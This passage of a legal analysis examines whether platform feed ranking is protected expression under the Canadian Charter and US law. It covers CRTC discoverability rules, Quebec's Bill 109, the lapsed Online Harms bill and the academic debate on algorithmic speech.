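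Defenders of the Act reply that it gives regulators no power to order the removal of lawful content. The Commission's explanation, reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, confirms that the Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws and bans any general duty to monitor what users post. Article 34 counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that suppressed lawful opinions to please the Commission would be creating a risk it must assess. Article 35 requires companies to give particular consideration to fundamental rights when they choose measures to reduce risks. Companies can challenge a final decision in the EU courts, which may cancel or reduce a fine.

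These safeguards answer the charge that Brussels censors posts, but they do less to address the concern about indirect pressure. A company can challenge a final decision but not a preliminary finding, and it may settle before a final decision is made. Morgan calculates that X was fined about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. If the addictive-design cases take as long, decisions would come in 2027 at the earliest, with appeals to follow. He sees the findings as opening offers in a negotiation, in which Meta could promise a redesign that no court has ruled it must make.

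Users have the weakest position in such a settlement. The DSA entitles them to an explanation when a platform demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, and lets them contest the decision. Neither ground applies to the widow whose videos TikTok spaces out because of their subject. She would not be told that her audience had shrunk and would have no decision to appeal. TikTok would have no reason to complain on her behalf, because it had agreed to the change.

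## Would ranking count as expression under the Canadian Charter?

No Canadian court appears to have decided, as of early December 2026, whether a platform expresses anything by ranking a feed. The question may arise soon, because the federal Bill C-34 would ban social media for young people, and its opponents expect a Charter challenge. *Would Banning Children from Social Media and AI Be Constitutional?* (2026), a post by one of those opponents, the Centre for Free Expression at Toronto Metropolitan University, predicts that Canadian courts would agree with the US Supreme Court that curating a feed is expression. Canadian precedent supports that prediction, and it lets a platform establish that ranking is expression with a much simpler argument than it needs in California.

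### A low first hurdle

Quebec prohibits commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, and a toy company challenged the ban in the 1980s. The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in that case, *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), set out the test for section 2(b) that courts still use. A judge first asks whether an activity conveys, or attempts to convey, a meaning. If it does, section 2(b) protects it unless its method, such as violence, or its location excludes it. The judge then asks whether the purpose or effect of the law is to restrict expression.

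The first step is easy to meet. The Court said that parking a car usually expresses nothing, but that an unmarried person who parks in a zone reserved for the spouses of government employees, to protest how spaces are allotted, is expressing something. By that standard, the companies that lost before Judge Davila in California would probably have won on this point. They attempt to convey a meaning, "we think you will find this content interesting", and under *Irwin Toy* it doesn't matter that the message is banal or carries no moral judgment.

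Some scholars think the test is too generous, and *Back To Basics* (Elliot, 2019) argues that the Court's broad definition of expression has no solid justification. But Canadian judges can define expression broadly because a finding of expression has limited legal consequences. Canada has no equivalent of strict scrutiny that applies automatically when a law is based on content. Courts review every limit on expression at the same stage, under section 1 of the Charter, where the government must prove that the limit is justified.

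Purpose and effect are harder to assess for ranking laws. A government aims at expression if it restricts content, or a form of expression tied to content, but not if it aims only at the physical consequences of what people do. The Court explained that a ban on handing out pamphlets aims at expression even if the government says it is worried about litter, while a ban on littering does not. When a law restricts expression only in its effect, the challenger has to show that the activity serves a value behind the guarantee of free expression, such as the search for truth or participation in political decisions.

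A duty to demote posts on a subject is clearly like the ban on pamphlets. A limit on the data that a feed may use looks more like the ban on littering if the legislature is worried about companies compiling records on people. If it is worried about how recommended videos affect the people who watch them, the limit belongs with the pamphlet ban instead, because the Court asked whether the harm lies in "the purported influence that the meaning has on the behaviour of others". California's law on minors' feeds would be hard to classify, since its legislature cited sleep and self-harm as well as time spent online. A social network could probably meet the test under either classification, because it carries enough political argument to connect its feed to one of the values.

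### Personalized feeds and bots

The best argument against protecting a personalized feed is that software produces it without anyone looking at the result. An Alberta judge considered a similar argument in 2025, in a case about Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of images from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police. Alberta's privacy statute requires consent to collect personal information, and its exception for "publicly available" information did not cover social media. Clearview claimed that this rule limited its expression.

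Justice Colin Feasby wrote that section 2(b) may extend to images gathered by a bot if the gathering belongs to "a process that leads to the conveyance of meaning" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Scraping is not expressive on its own, as the law firm Deeth Williams Wall notes in its account of the ruling. The scoring stage of a feed is similar, since multiplying a predicted reaction by a weight conveys no meaning by itself but helps produce the page that the user sees. A Canadian judge who followed Feasby would therefore have less reason than Judge Davila to separate scoring from the rest of the feed.

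Feasby's decision does not bind appeal courts and may be overturned. The Alberta OIPC's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the provincial privacy commissioner's record of the case, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026, and no outcome has been reported. Feasby quoted the legal scholar Richard Moon, who bases freedom of expression on human agency and on people creating meaning together. An appeal court that took that view further might doubt whether a ranking that no person reviews deserves any protection, which is close to Justice Barrett's concern in *Moody*.

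A platform has a much weaker claim to expression when its feed is chronological. Justice Alito thought that a compilation in order of time expresses nothing. Under *Irwin Toy*, the platform could still argue that it is telling users what is new, even though the order depends only on when items were posted. This will rarely matter, because legislatures tend to require chronological feeds rather than forbid them, and a platform that objects is defending the personalized feed that the law displaces. Users have their own claims with either kind of feed, because the Supreme Court of Canada has held since *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), a case about French-only shop signs, that section 2(b) protects listeners as well as speakers.

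No search engine was a party to the Clearview case, but Feasby described running one as "valuable expressive activity" and found that the consent rule, read literally, would stop Google from indexing pictures of people in Alberta. Largely for that reason, he struck some words from the regulation so that the exception to the consent rule would cover whatever people intentionally make public. He took it as common knowledge that search engines matter to how people find information, and judged the rule by its effect on them. In the United States, by contrast, NetChoice lost its challenge to California's feed rules partly because it had not shown how they affected services outside the record.

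Clearview still lost because Alberta's statute also requires a company to have a reasonable purpose for using personal information, and Feasby upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. Scassa writes in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* that this leaves the company little to celebrate in practice. A legislature that wants to restrict the data behind feeds could learn from this result. The rigid consent rule failed because it treated search engines and facial recognition databases alike, while the open-ended reasonableness standard survived because a regulator applies it to one company's purpose at a time. American courts have tended to prefer rigid rules over open-ended standards. The Ninth Circuit, for example, found California's ban on "materially detrimental" uses of children's data probably too vague.

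### Google is not a journalist

Canadian courts have come closest to classifying a ranked page in a privacy dispute that began in 2017. A man complained that Google searches for his name returned links to outdated and inaccurate news articles, and that he had suffered an assault, discrimination at work and severe stigma as a result. He wanted Google to remove the links from those results. Google replied that PIPEDA, the federal privacy statute, did not apply, partly because the statute exempts information that an organization uses only for journalistic purposes.

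The Privacy Commissioner asked the Federal Court whether that exemption covered Google's search engine. The trial judge held that it did not, reasoning that a search engine has no control over the content, expresses no opinion and creates nothing. She compared search results to hyperlinks, citing the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling that linking to a page does not amount to publishing it. The Federal Court of Appeal (2023) agreed with the result by two votes to one, but on a narrower ground. Justice John Laskin wrote that Google ranks pages by their likely relevance to the user and is "agnostic" about whether they contain journalism, so journalism cannot be its purpose, let alone its only one.

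Justice Wyman Webb dissented. He compared Google to a shop that sells newspapers and to a radio presenter who finds an article and reads it on air. He thought the statute should not apply to a search engine that leads someone to the same article, since it would not apply to the shop or the presenter.

A government defending a ranking law would quote both courts' descriptions of Google as indifferent to content to argue that its rankings express nothing. Those descriptions resemble Judge Davila's mirror analogy. But the courts were interpreting an exemption for journalism, which is a much narrower category than expression. Toy advertisements, for example, are expression but not journalism. Google could also answer that it does care about relevance. Telling someone "these pages best answer your question" conveys a meaning, whatever the pages contain.

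The court did not decide the Charter question. Google had tried to add it to the case, but the judges held that the Commissioner could choose what to refer, and Laskin wrote that constitutionality "remains open". Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer, called the decision frustrating for that reason. In August 2025 the Commissioner finished his investigation and found that Canadians have a right to have links removed from searches for their names in limited circumstances, when the risk of serious harm outweighs the public's interest in finding the information that way. The articles would stay online and could still be found with other search terms. Google refused, and according to Canadian Lawyer's *Canadians can de-list some information from search engine results* it said courts should define any such right.

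Canadian courts may now have to decide whether ranking is expression. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced on 28 August that the Commissioner had asked the court to order Google to comply. Google will presumably argue that the order would violate its own freedom of expression and that of publishers and its users. The Centre for Free Expression's *The “right to be forgotten” arrives in Canada* (2026) finds merit in the publishers' claim, but calls proving an infringement "a relatively low bar" and expects most of the argument to concern justification. A judge could find that the order limits publishers' and readers' freedom of expression without deciding whether the list of results is Google's own speech.

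### What a company may be made to say

Canadian law also protects a right not to speak. The first leading cases came from labour law. In *National Bank* (1984), a federal labour board found that a bank had closed a branch to get rid of a union, and ordered the bank's president to send employees a letter that the board had largely drafted. The Supreme Court of Canada set the order aside. Justice Jean Beetz called such a penalty totalitarian and remarked that the Charter's freedoms must prohibit forcing anyone to voice opinions they do not hold.

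In *Slaight Communications* (1989) the Court allowed a milder order. An adjudicator had found that a radio station unjustly dismissed a salesman, and ordered it to give him a reference letter stating his sales targets and results. The station could answer inquiries about him only by sending that letter. The Court held that the order limited the station's expression but was justified, partly because the facts in the letter were undisputed. The Court reached this result by balancing, while an American judge might reach it through the *Zauderer* exception for plain facts.

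*Lavigne* (1991) distinguishes paying for speech from being made to speak. A college teacher who had not joined his union objected to its spending part of his compulsory dues on political causes. The justices found no violation of his freedom of expression. Justice Bertha Wilson stressed that nobody would think the union's causes were his, and that he remained free to disown them.

That reasoning would help a government defend an order to carry certain posts, since users seldom take a stranger's video for the platform's opinion. It would help less in defending an order to rank a video first, because the platform would itself have to recommend the video. If users believe the feed shows what the platform expects them to like, such an order makes the platform tell them something untrue.

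The tobacco cases suggest how to deal with this problem. A federal statute required health warnings on cigarette packets and did not let manufacturers attribute them to the government. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995) the Court struck that requirement down, five to four, because the government had not shown that attributed warnings would work less well. Parliament then passed a law allowing attribution. When regulations enlarged the warnings to half of the packet's main panels, manufacturers sued again, and in *JTI-Macdonald* (2007) the Court unanimously held that the requirement limited their expression but was justified.

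The packet is a fairly good model for a feed because space on both is limited, and whatever the state places there displaces something the company would have chosen. The two decisions imply that a labelled row of works, with a note that Canadian rules require it, would be much easier to defend than a hidden adjustment to the ranking score.

There is less law on editorial choice. In 1974 the *Vancouver Sun* refused a classified advertisement for subscriptions to *Gay Tide*, and the Gay Alliance Toward Equality complained under British Columbia's human rights code, which barred businesses from denying anyone, without reasonable cause, a service customarily available to the public. In *Gay Alliance v. Vancouver Sun* (1979), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the newspaper, holding that the code did not govern what a newspaper prints and that freedom of the press includes refusing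 material that runs against the paper's views. Three dissenting justices thought the classified page was a service like any other, unlike the paper's news or opinion columns.

Platforms could cite the majority, but the case is a weaker precedent than *Tornillo* because it predates the Charter and the justices were interpreting a provincial statute rather than striking one down. The dissenters' distinction between a newspaper's columns and its classified page also resembles Judge Davila's distinction between content standards and personalized scoring. A court could revive the dissenters' distinction by asking which part of a feed is more like the classified page. The Charter does name "freedom of the press and other media of communication", and a social network could claim to be one of those media, even though two courts have held that Google's search engine is not journalism.

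### An optional feed, step by step

If Parliament copied Article 38 of the DSA and required large platforms to offer a version of each feed without profiling, a Canadian court would probably find that this limits the platforms' expression, as the General Court did in Amazon's case. Calling the requirement a data rule would not be enough to avoid that finding. In *United Food and Commercial Workers* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Alberta's privacy law violated the Charter when it stopped a union from recording and using images of people who crossed its picket line. If the court found a limit, the government would have to justify it under the *Oakes* test.

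A law regulating ranking would first need a pressing and substantial objective. Giving people some control over their personal information qualifies, and Clearview conceded this. Under *Irwin Toy*, the government must rely on an aim the legislature had when it passed the law, but it may use current evidence to show that the aim still matters.

The aim Parliament chooses affects the next step, rational connection. An option without profiling obviously gives users more control over how a platform uses their data. If Parliament instead said it wanted to reduce depression among teenagers, the government would have to rely on disputed research. The Centre for Free Expression's post on the proposed ban cites Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge on one side. On the other, it cites Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who found only very small effects in large datasets. The platforms would also argue that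 few teenagers are likely to choose a duller feed.

Canadian courts do not require scientific proof to justify limits on expression. In *Irwin Toy*, a 3–2 majority of the Supreme Court upheld a total ban on advertising to children although milder options were available, and said it would not "take a restrictive approach to social science evidence" when legislatures protect vulnerable groups. This deference has limits. In *RJR-MacDonald*, the government lost its ban on tobacco advertising after refusing to produce its own research on alternatives, and the majority said that deference does not relieve the state of its burden of justification.

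When Canadian courts strike down a limit on expression, it is usually because the limit fails the minimal impairment test. A law requiring platforms to offer an optional feed without profiling has a strong case on that test, because the platform keeps its profiled feed and may design the alternative. A duty to explain the ranking would be milder, but it would not change how the platform uses the user's data. The main risk is a careless definition of profiling. If it included a person's search terms or the accounts she follows, the law would repeat the mistake that Feasby found in Alberta's regulation, and a court might strike out those words and keep the rest.

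At the last step, if few people used the option, the benefit would be modest, but so would the harm to expression, which would fall mainly on creators whose posts the unprofiled feed failed to match with the right viewers. The government would also argue that the platform's ranking is commercial expression, which the Court has generally found easier to limit than political speech. Feasby said that proportionate regulation often suits the character of commercial expression, rather than starting from the idea that such expression has low value. His approach makes little difference for a shop's recommendations but leaves more room to protect a news feed. The optional feed should pass under either approach.

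A ban on profiled feeds for minors would be harder to defend, but *Irwin Toy* gives it a better starting point than anything in American law, because the Court accepted that the state may protect children from persuasion designed to influence them. Opponents of Bill C-34 argue that a complete ban on social media goes too far because the harm may come from particular features, including engagement-maximizing recommendations, which Parliament could regulate instead. The government could use that argument to defend a rule on ranking.

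### Promotion by order

A duty to promote certain works is aimed at content, so it would almost certainly limit expression, and the dispute is over whether the limit is justified. The debate so far has been about the Online Streaming Act, which lets a federal regulator require services to make Canadian programs easier to find. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and one of the Act's most persistent critics, argued that a regulator that decides which videos a platform must favour also decides which ones lose viewers. He objected most strongly to extending this to videos that ordinary users post. Geist (2026) now argues that the social media ban in Bill C-34 would also infringe section 2(b), and notes that France's constitutional court struck down a similar ban in August on much the same grounds.

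Pierre Trudel, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who sat on the panel whose report led to the reform, defended the reform against the charge that it threatened free expression. The federal justice department also published reasons for thinking it consistent with the Charter. Supporters can point to the Canadian music quotas that radio stations have been subject to for decades. But those stations hold licences to use scarce frequencies, and everyone listening to a station hears the same song. A quota in a personalized feed would have to displace a different item for each user, and the government would need evidence that people then watch the promoted work instead of scrolling past it.

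Section 33 of the Charter gives a legislature that expects to lose on section 2(b) an option that no American state has. Parliament or a province can declare that a statute operates despite certain rights, including freedom of expression. The declaration expires after five years, but the legislature may renew it. Such a declaration once protected Quebec's ban on advertising to children, and the Supreme Court of Canada reached the free-speech question in *Irwin Toy* only because the declaration had lapsed in June 1987.

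## What do Canadian laws ask of recommender systems?

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Broadcasting Act* (2023), known as the Online Streaming Act, gave the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) the power to make streaming services promote Canadian works. The CRTC has long supervised radio and television, and the Act extended its authority to online services. Netflix and Spotify need no licence, but the CRTC can set conditions on how they operate in Canada.

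### The power and its limits

Section 9.1(1)(e) of the Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991) now gives the CRTC its power over ranking. It lets the CRTC set conditions on "the presentation of programs and programming services for selection by the public", including the "discoverability of Canadian programs". A home page, a list of search results and a row of recommendations all present programs for selection. The CRTC can also set quotas for Canadian and French-language programs, but only among programs that a service selects itself. Section 9.1(1)(e) has no such restriction, so the CRTC can use it to regulate how a service ranks material that other people supply.

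One of the objectives that the Act requires the CRTC to pursue was written with recommender systems in mind. Under it, online services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages, and must ensure that any means of controlling the programming "generates results allowing its discovery".

Section 9.1(8) bars the CRTC from using its discoverability power to make an order "that would require the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code".

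User-generated content caused the most heated argument while the bill was before Parliament. Under section 4.1, the Act "does not apply in respect of a program that is uploaded" by one user of a social media service for others to watch, and under another provision, posting a video does not make someone a broadcaster. But section 4.2 lets the CRTC bring some uploads back under the Act by regulation, "in a manner that is consistent with freedom of expression". The CRTC must consider whether the upload earns money, whether a licensed or registered broadcaster has also shown it, and whether it has a unique identifier under an international standard. It cannot include a video if neither the uploader nor the copyright owner earns money from it.

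A record label's official music video on YouTube could meet all three criteria. A home cook whose videos carry advertisements meets only the first, but the Act does not require all three, so its text alone does not protect her. She is protected by a policy direction from November 2023, in which the federal cabinet told the CRTC not to regulate the programs of social media creators. A later cabinet could change that direction without going back to Parliament. Even if the direction stays in place, her videos could lose viewers if YouTube had to recommend the label's video more often.

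### An outcome but not an algorithm

Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee in June 2022 that he would work within section 9.1(8) by having platforms manipulate their own algorithms to produce outcomes the CRTC had chosen, rather than manipulating the algorithms himself. The 2023 policy direction similarly instructs the CRTC to prefer outcome-based rules that minimize the need for services to change their algorithms.

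Regulating this way has practical advantages. Engineers change ranking software constantly, so an order that specified a formula would soon be obsolete. The company can also keep its code secret and look for the cheapest way to comply.

Senators also heard testimony, which seems right, that the difference between an outcome and an algorithm does not settle the Charter question. Section 2(b) protects expression, and viewers see the page, not the code. An order that named the title for every position on Netflix's home page would not prescribe any code, but it would leave Netflix no say over what the page shows. An order limiting how much any service's formula may count completed viewings would interfere with the algorithm but leave open which programs come first. Section 9.1(8) would permit the first order and might well forbid the second, even though the first restricts expression more.

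The limit could still help an order pass the minimal impairment test, because a service that can choose its own method keeps more freedom than one that must use the regulator's.

### One row in five

Suppose the CRTC ordered that one row in five on a streaming service's home page show Canadian programs. The page has 20 rows, which the software chooses and ranks by the chance that the user will play something from each. For one user, only one Canadian row ranks high enough to appear. The order requires four, so the service must replace three non-Canadian rows with Canadian ones.

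Suppose the lowest-scoring Canadian row that must be added has a score of 0.04, and the highest-scoring of the three rows that must be removed has 0.06. The service could multiply every Canadian row's score by slightly more than 1.5 to bring the fourth Canadian row onto the page, or it could reserve four places for Canadian rows and leave the scores unchanged. The order complies with section 9.1(8) because it mentions neither method. But if the service uses the multiplier, the CRTC has in effect set a minimum weight for Canadian programs on this user's page. The weight will differ for someone who watches Quebec dramas every night, because her page may already have five Canadian rows.

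The service might also put all four rows at the bottom, where few people scroll. The CRTC could prevent this by requiring one of the first five rows to be Canadian. That would help Canadian producers more but leave the service less control over its page.

To justify the order, the government could point out that the service still controls sixteen rows and can use its predictions to choose which Canadian programs go in the other four.

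Labelling would matter too, as it did in the tobacco cases. A row headed "Canadian programs" shows viewers why the titles are there, but viewers will assume that a Canadian title in a row called "Because you watched" was chosen to match their taste. Mixing Canadian titles into such rows probably promotes them better, because viewers can't avoid them by skipping one row, but it is harder to defend.

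### What the CRTC has decided so far

The framework that the CRTC (2026) published on 21 May treats content as discoverable if it is "made available and visible to audiences", even when they are not looking for it. The CRTC expects services to present Canadian and Indigenous content prominently, make it easy to find, and measure the results. Its examples include fair placement in search results and carousels, filters for French-language works, and counts of how often users see a Canadian title and click on it. The CRTC has not ordered services to give this content a fixed share of rows, such as one in five.

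The CRTC does not want services to confine Canadian content to "Canada-specific silos". It suggests placing this content in general categories and playlists, which is harder to defend than a labelled row. These are expectations and examples, so a service could still offer a labelled row, but probably not as its only measure.

The CRTC called industry-wide targets "premature". There is no accepted way to measure how visible a program is on different services, and the titles that services now recommend as Canadian may not meet the official definition. After another consultation, the CRTC will set binding conditions for individual services. Each service will be expected to propose commitments, measure its starting point, and work towards targets. The CRTC plans a first review after three years of reporting, and may then set rules for the whole industry.

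Commissioner Bram Abramson dissented, although he supported the general direction. He called the approach "regulation in the shadow of regulation" and thought the CRTC should have begun work at once on a shared data standard that identifies Canadian works. Without one, he argued, each service will report in its own way and nobody will be able to compare the results. His objection also bears on the Charter, because a government that must prove a rule works will need comparable figures across services.

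### Courts and trade talks

Foreign streaming services have challenged the Act in court over payments, but no court appears to have ruled on the discoverability power. In 2024 the CRTC ordered large online services to pay 5 percent of their Canadian revenues towards Canadian content, which the services appealed. According to Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026), they have never paid because the courts suspended the requirement.

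The CRTC raised streamers' financial contributions to 15 percent on the day it published the discoverability framework. Thirteen days later the federal government told it to back down and promised the sector $600 million instead. The American streamers' trade association and the US ambassador had both objected to the policy (Karadeglija 2026, *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*). In July the government told the Federal Court of Appeal that it also meant to eliminate the original 5 percent contribution (Global News, *Ottawa seeks to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ Cancon base contributions*).

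Ottawa did not make the same concession on discoverability. Janice Charette, Canada's chief trade negotiator with the United States, told CBC that the Americans were still asking Canada to remove those provisions in the final session on 21 August. Appleton, who quotes her, acknowledges that Washington denies this and doubts that any single issue ended the talks. When they collapsed, American tariffs of 50 percent took effect on billions of dollars of Canadian goods. Within days, the CRTC said it would go ahead with the discoverability proceedings but had not settled the dates (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules*).

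Geist (2026) argues in *Culture Off the Table?* that the government will give up compulsory payments, once the cornerstone of cultural protection, but keep its power over how services distribute and promote culture. If he is right, Canada is giving up the part of the Act that resembles a tax and keeping the part that raises the free-expression question.

That position could still change. In November an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple again complained to American trade negotiators about discoverability, according to *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026). The government has also promised the CRTC a new policy direction, but it had not appeared by 10 November, according to *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (Geist, 2026). Such a direction binds the CRTC, though the government must first publish a draft and allow at least 30 days for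 comments.

### Quebec's own law

Quebec adopted a separate law, Bill 109, in December 2025 to make French-language cultural content easier to discover online. It applies to services that offer music, video or audiobooks, and to makers of smart televisions and similar devices. Services must register with the province, and interfaces must be in French by default. The law also adds a right to discover French-language cultural content to Quebec's charter of rights. It leaves the government to decide by regulation how much French-language content services must offer and how they must present it, so the law's effect on ranking depends on those regulations.

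In *Ford v. Quebec*, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's requirement that shop signs be only in French, but said the province could have required French to be markedly predominant. This is a useful precedent for Quebec, because requiring French-language songs to be easy to find on Spotify is much less demanding than requiring predominance. The analogy is imperfect, because a shopkeeper who must add French to a sign still chooses the message, whereas Spotify would have to recommend different songs.

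A service that challenged Bill 109 might do better by arguing that Quebec had no power to pass it. Only Parliament may regulate broadcasting. In *Irwin Toy*, the Court let Quebec's advertising ban apply to television because the province was regulating advertisers, not broadcasters. Bill 109, however, regulates the services themselves. Quebec would have to argue that an on-demand catalogue is not broadcasting in the constitutional sense, or that the law is really about culture and language. A court that decided the case on this ground would not need to rule on freedom of expression.

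### Bill C-63 and what followed

Federal online-harms legislation would have pushed some content down instead of up. The government introduced Bill C-63, which mainly consisted of a proposed Online Harms Act, on 26 February 2024. CAN-TECH Law (2024), a Canadian technology-law association, observed that the bill's rules for platforms were less controversial than earlier plans and that its provisions on hate speech and hate crimes were getting all the attention.

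The platform rules covered seven kinds of harmful content, including material that foments hatred, incites violence, sexually victimizes a child or induces a child to harm themselves. A social media company would have had to take adequate measures to reduce users' risk of exposure to this content, and to explain those measures in a digital safety plan submitted to a new commission. It would also have had to build in design features to protect children.

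The duty would have applied to recommender systems because it concerned users' exposure to harmful content. A video that encourages self-harm may reach only twelve people until the feed starts recommending it. To assess its risks, a company would therefore have had to find out what its ranking promoted. Demoting a category of videos or changing the value function could have counted as a measure to reduce those risks. The bill left the choice of measures to the company and did not require any that unreasonably or disproportionately limited users' expression.

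This resembles the risk duties in the EU's Digital Services Act but covers a much narrower range of harms. Election disinformation would usually have fallen outside the seven Canadian categories, so the commission could not have asked a platform to demote it.

Bill C-63 lapsed in January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament. In spring 2026 the Wire Report, an Ottawa trade publication, cited a child-protection advocate as saying that the culture minister, Marc Miller, hoped to introduce a new online-harms bill before the summer. The bill now in dispute, C-34, would ban social media for young people, but the ban would not affect how platforms rank posts for adults.

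### Which duty is harder to justify?

Courts would probably find that both kinds of duty limit expression, because Parliament would be acting on what posts or programs contain. The two would differ in how hard they are to justify.

The government would have strong precedents for defending a duty like the one in Bill C-63. The Supreme Court of Canada has upheld laws against hate propaganda and child sexual abuse material, accepting that such expression does serious harm and has little value. Borderline content is harder to handle. Software may confuse a teenager's story of recovering from self-harm with a video that encourages it, and she may never learn that the platform has demoted her post. But that is mainly a reason to regulate how companies carry out the duty, for example by requiring them to notify users and let them object.

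A duty to promote Canadian works burdens expression that nobody considers harmful. In the example of one row in five, the three rows that disappear might hold Korean dramas or British comedies, which lose their places only because of where they come from. The government can answer that the order removes nothing from the catalogue and favours no opinion, but it would still have to show that Canadian works are hard to find without the rule and that people watch more of them with it. The CRTC itself says that nobody yet has a standard way to measure this. A numerical quota would therefore raise the harder Charter problem.

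For now, the CRTC's framework resembles the duties in Bill C-63 in form, since services choose their own measures, track the results and report them. A Charter challenge becomes much more likely once the CRTC sets a numerical requirement in a particular service's conditions, which it has not yet done.

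## Do the arguments that ranking is speech hold up?

In the United States, unlike in Canada, the outcome of a case can depend on whether ranking is speech, so American law professors have debated this since search engines became the usual way to find things online. Some see ranking as an editor's work, and others see it as a tool, advice or a service like the telephone. Another group would ask what users could lose from a rule, however ranking is classified.

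The differences are easier to see in three simplified services. The first is a search page that orders websites by relevance to a query. The second is a feed that orders posts only by how people have behaved, with no information about what the posts contain. The third is a feed that shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

### Engineers as editors

Around 2012, competitors accused Google of placing its own listings above theirs, and Google commissioned a legal defence, *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012). The paper compares a search page to a guidebook, whose writers choose which restaurants to mention and how prominently. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, said on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that he had written it "as an advocate, and not as a disinterested academic". The *Moody* majority later made a similar argument.

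Volokh and Falk's central argument is that people decide how the software predicts usefulness. Google's engineers judged that the number of links pointing to a site was a good measure of its value. A computer applied that judgment to far more sites than any staff could read, but the judgment was still the engineers'. Volokh and Falk do not think personalization weakens the argument, because results that fit a user's location and history are more valuable to her.

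Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, reached much the same conclusion from precedent. In *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), he argues that the Supreme Court's decisions cover any algorithmic output that involves a substantive communication. As long as people make the substantive editorial decisions, he writes, "inserting computers into the process does not eliminate the communication" (quoted in Duke Law Magazine's *AI and Speech*). He adds in the introduction that excluding such output would take "a radical revamping" of free speech law (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. Stuart Benjamin on Algorithms and Speech*).

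Tim Wu of Columbia University has the best objection to the newspaper comparison. Editors commission or endorse their articles, so people say "look what the *Washington Post* said", but nobody who finds a website through Google says "it was interesting what Google had to say". Volokh and Falk can answer from *Hurley*, where it was enough that spectators would think the organizers had found each contingent worthy of a place in the parade. Users do assume that Google thought a link worth showing. That answer is good enough doctrinally for a search page, but it depends on somebody having judged the worth of what is shown.

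### Car alarms and coffee makers

In *Machine Speech* (2013), Wu argues that sending a message is not sufficient for First Amendment protection. If it were, the Amendment would protect car alarms, whose software determines when to send a particular message that everyone in the street understands. Wu thinks courts already avoid such results by refusing to protect communication that is mainly functional, although they rarely explain why.

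Wu finds that courts refuse speech protection in two groups of cases. The first involves telephone companies and couriers, which carry other people's messages without choosing them and so have no speech rights in what they carry. The second involves navigational charts, contracts and wills, which consist of words or symbols but perform a task. Wu puts directions from a mapping program in the second group. A woman sued Google, saying that Google Maps had sent her walking onto a freeway, where a car hit her. Google claimed that the directions were protected speech. The court did not decide that point, but Wu would reject the claim because the map was meant to get her somewhere, not to influence her views.

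A search page is a harder case, but Wu concludes that it is a tool, a powerful index that points users to information without adopting it. The judge in *Search King* called search results opinions, but that reasoning is far too broad, since it would also make a will an opinion because it ranks a person's relatives.

Wu thinks courts should still review a law that regulates a tool if the government's motive is censorship. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on social media, so H.B. 20 could fail on Wu's theory too. The challenge to the law would rest mainly on the rights of the people whose posts and reading the state was trying to control.

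Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had earlier taken a similar position in *Federal Search Commission?* (Pasquale and Bracha 2007), arguing that the First Amendment permits rules against manipulating search results and that neither competition nor better technology was likely to stop the manipulation. Wu borrows their observation that search companies describe themselves as mere infrastructure when someone complains about a listed site. Eric Goldman objected, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, that the paper deals mainly with deliberate, manual action against a particular website. His objection has more force since *Moody*, because a person who decides to push down one site is doing something very like editing, which is the conduct courts are now most likely to protect.

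Wu's distinction between tools and speech is hard to apply in borderline cases. He says that a tool serves the user while speech tries to persuade her, but an encyclopedia serves its readers and is fully protected. In one case that both sides discuss, a federal appeals court protected an encyclopedia of mushrooms and contrasted it with aeronautical charts, for which courts had allowed damages. Volokh and Falk's explanation is that a pilot simply applies a chart, whereas a reader can weigh what an encyclopedia or a search page offers, often with some scepticism. Their test is better than Wu's, but it does not support protecting every ranking. A user chooses among ten links, but she makes no choice when an app plays the next video automatically, so that recommendation works more like the chart.

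Wu wrote that automated choices should generally not get full protection unless a person makes a specific choice about specific content. A reply from the Cato Institute asked how much human intervention would turn an automatic roundup of links into protected speech. Grafanaki (2019) suggested a workable answer for social networks, treating decisions about whether a post may stay up as editorial and the software that helps people navigate the remaining posts as outside core First Amendment doctrine. Seven years later, Judge Davila drew almost the same line for the California feeds.

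### The bribed concierge

James Grimmelmann thought both camps overlooked the person searching. The abstract of his *Speech Engines* (2014) describes search engines as advisors to users who are actively looking for something. He argues that the law should ensure that users have access to good search engines and that those engines are loyal to them.

Users' aims are too varied for any ranking to be correct, so loyalty can't mean giving the right answer. *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a post on Grimmelmann's blog The Laboratorium, argues that the state may not intervene because it disagrees with the results, but may act when a search engine returns results that its operator believes are less relevant to the user than others it knows of. His example in Communications of the ACM is a hotel concierge who recommends a restaurant because the chef slipped him cash. The guest could complain about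 that, but not just because he disliked the food.

This test is practical for courts because the company's software keeps a record of what the company considers relevant. In the earlier example with two posts, the formula scored A above B. If the company showed B first because B's maker had secretly paid for it, a judge could find that the user was misled without forming any view of the posts. But a company can put its bias into the formula. A judge could not tell from the number alone whether X's default multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow is an honest estimate of what she wants or serves some purpose of X's own.

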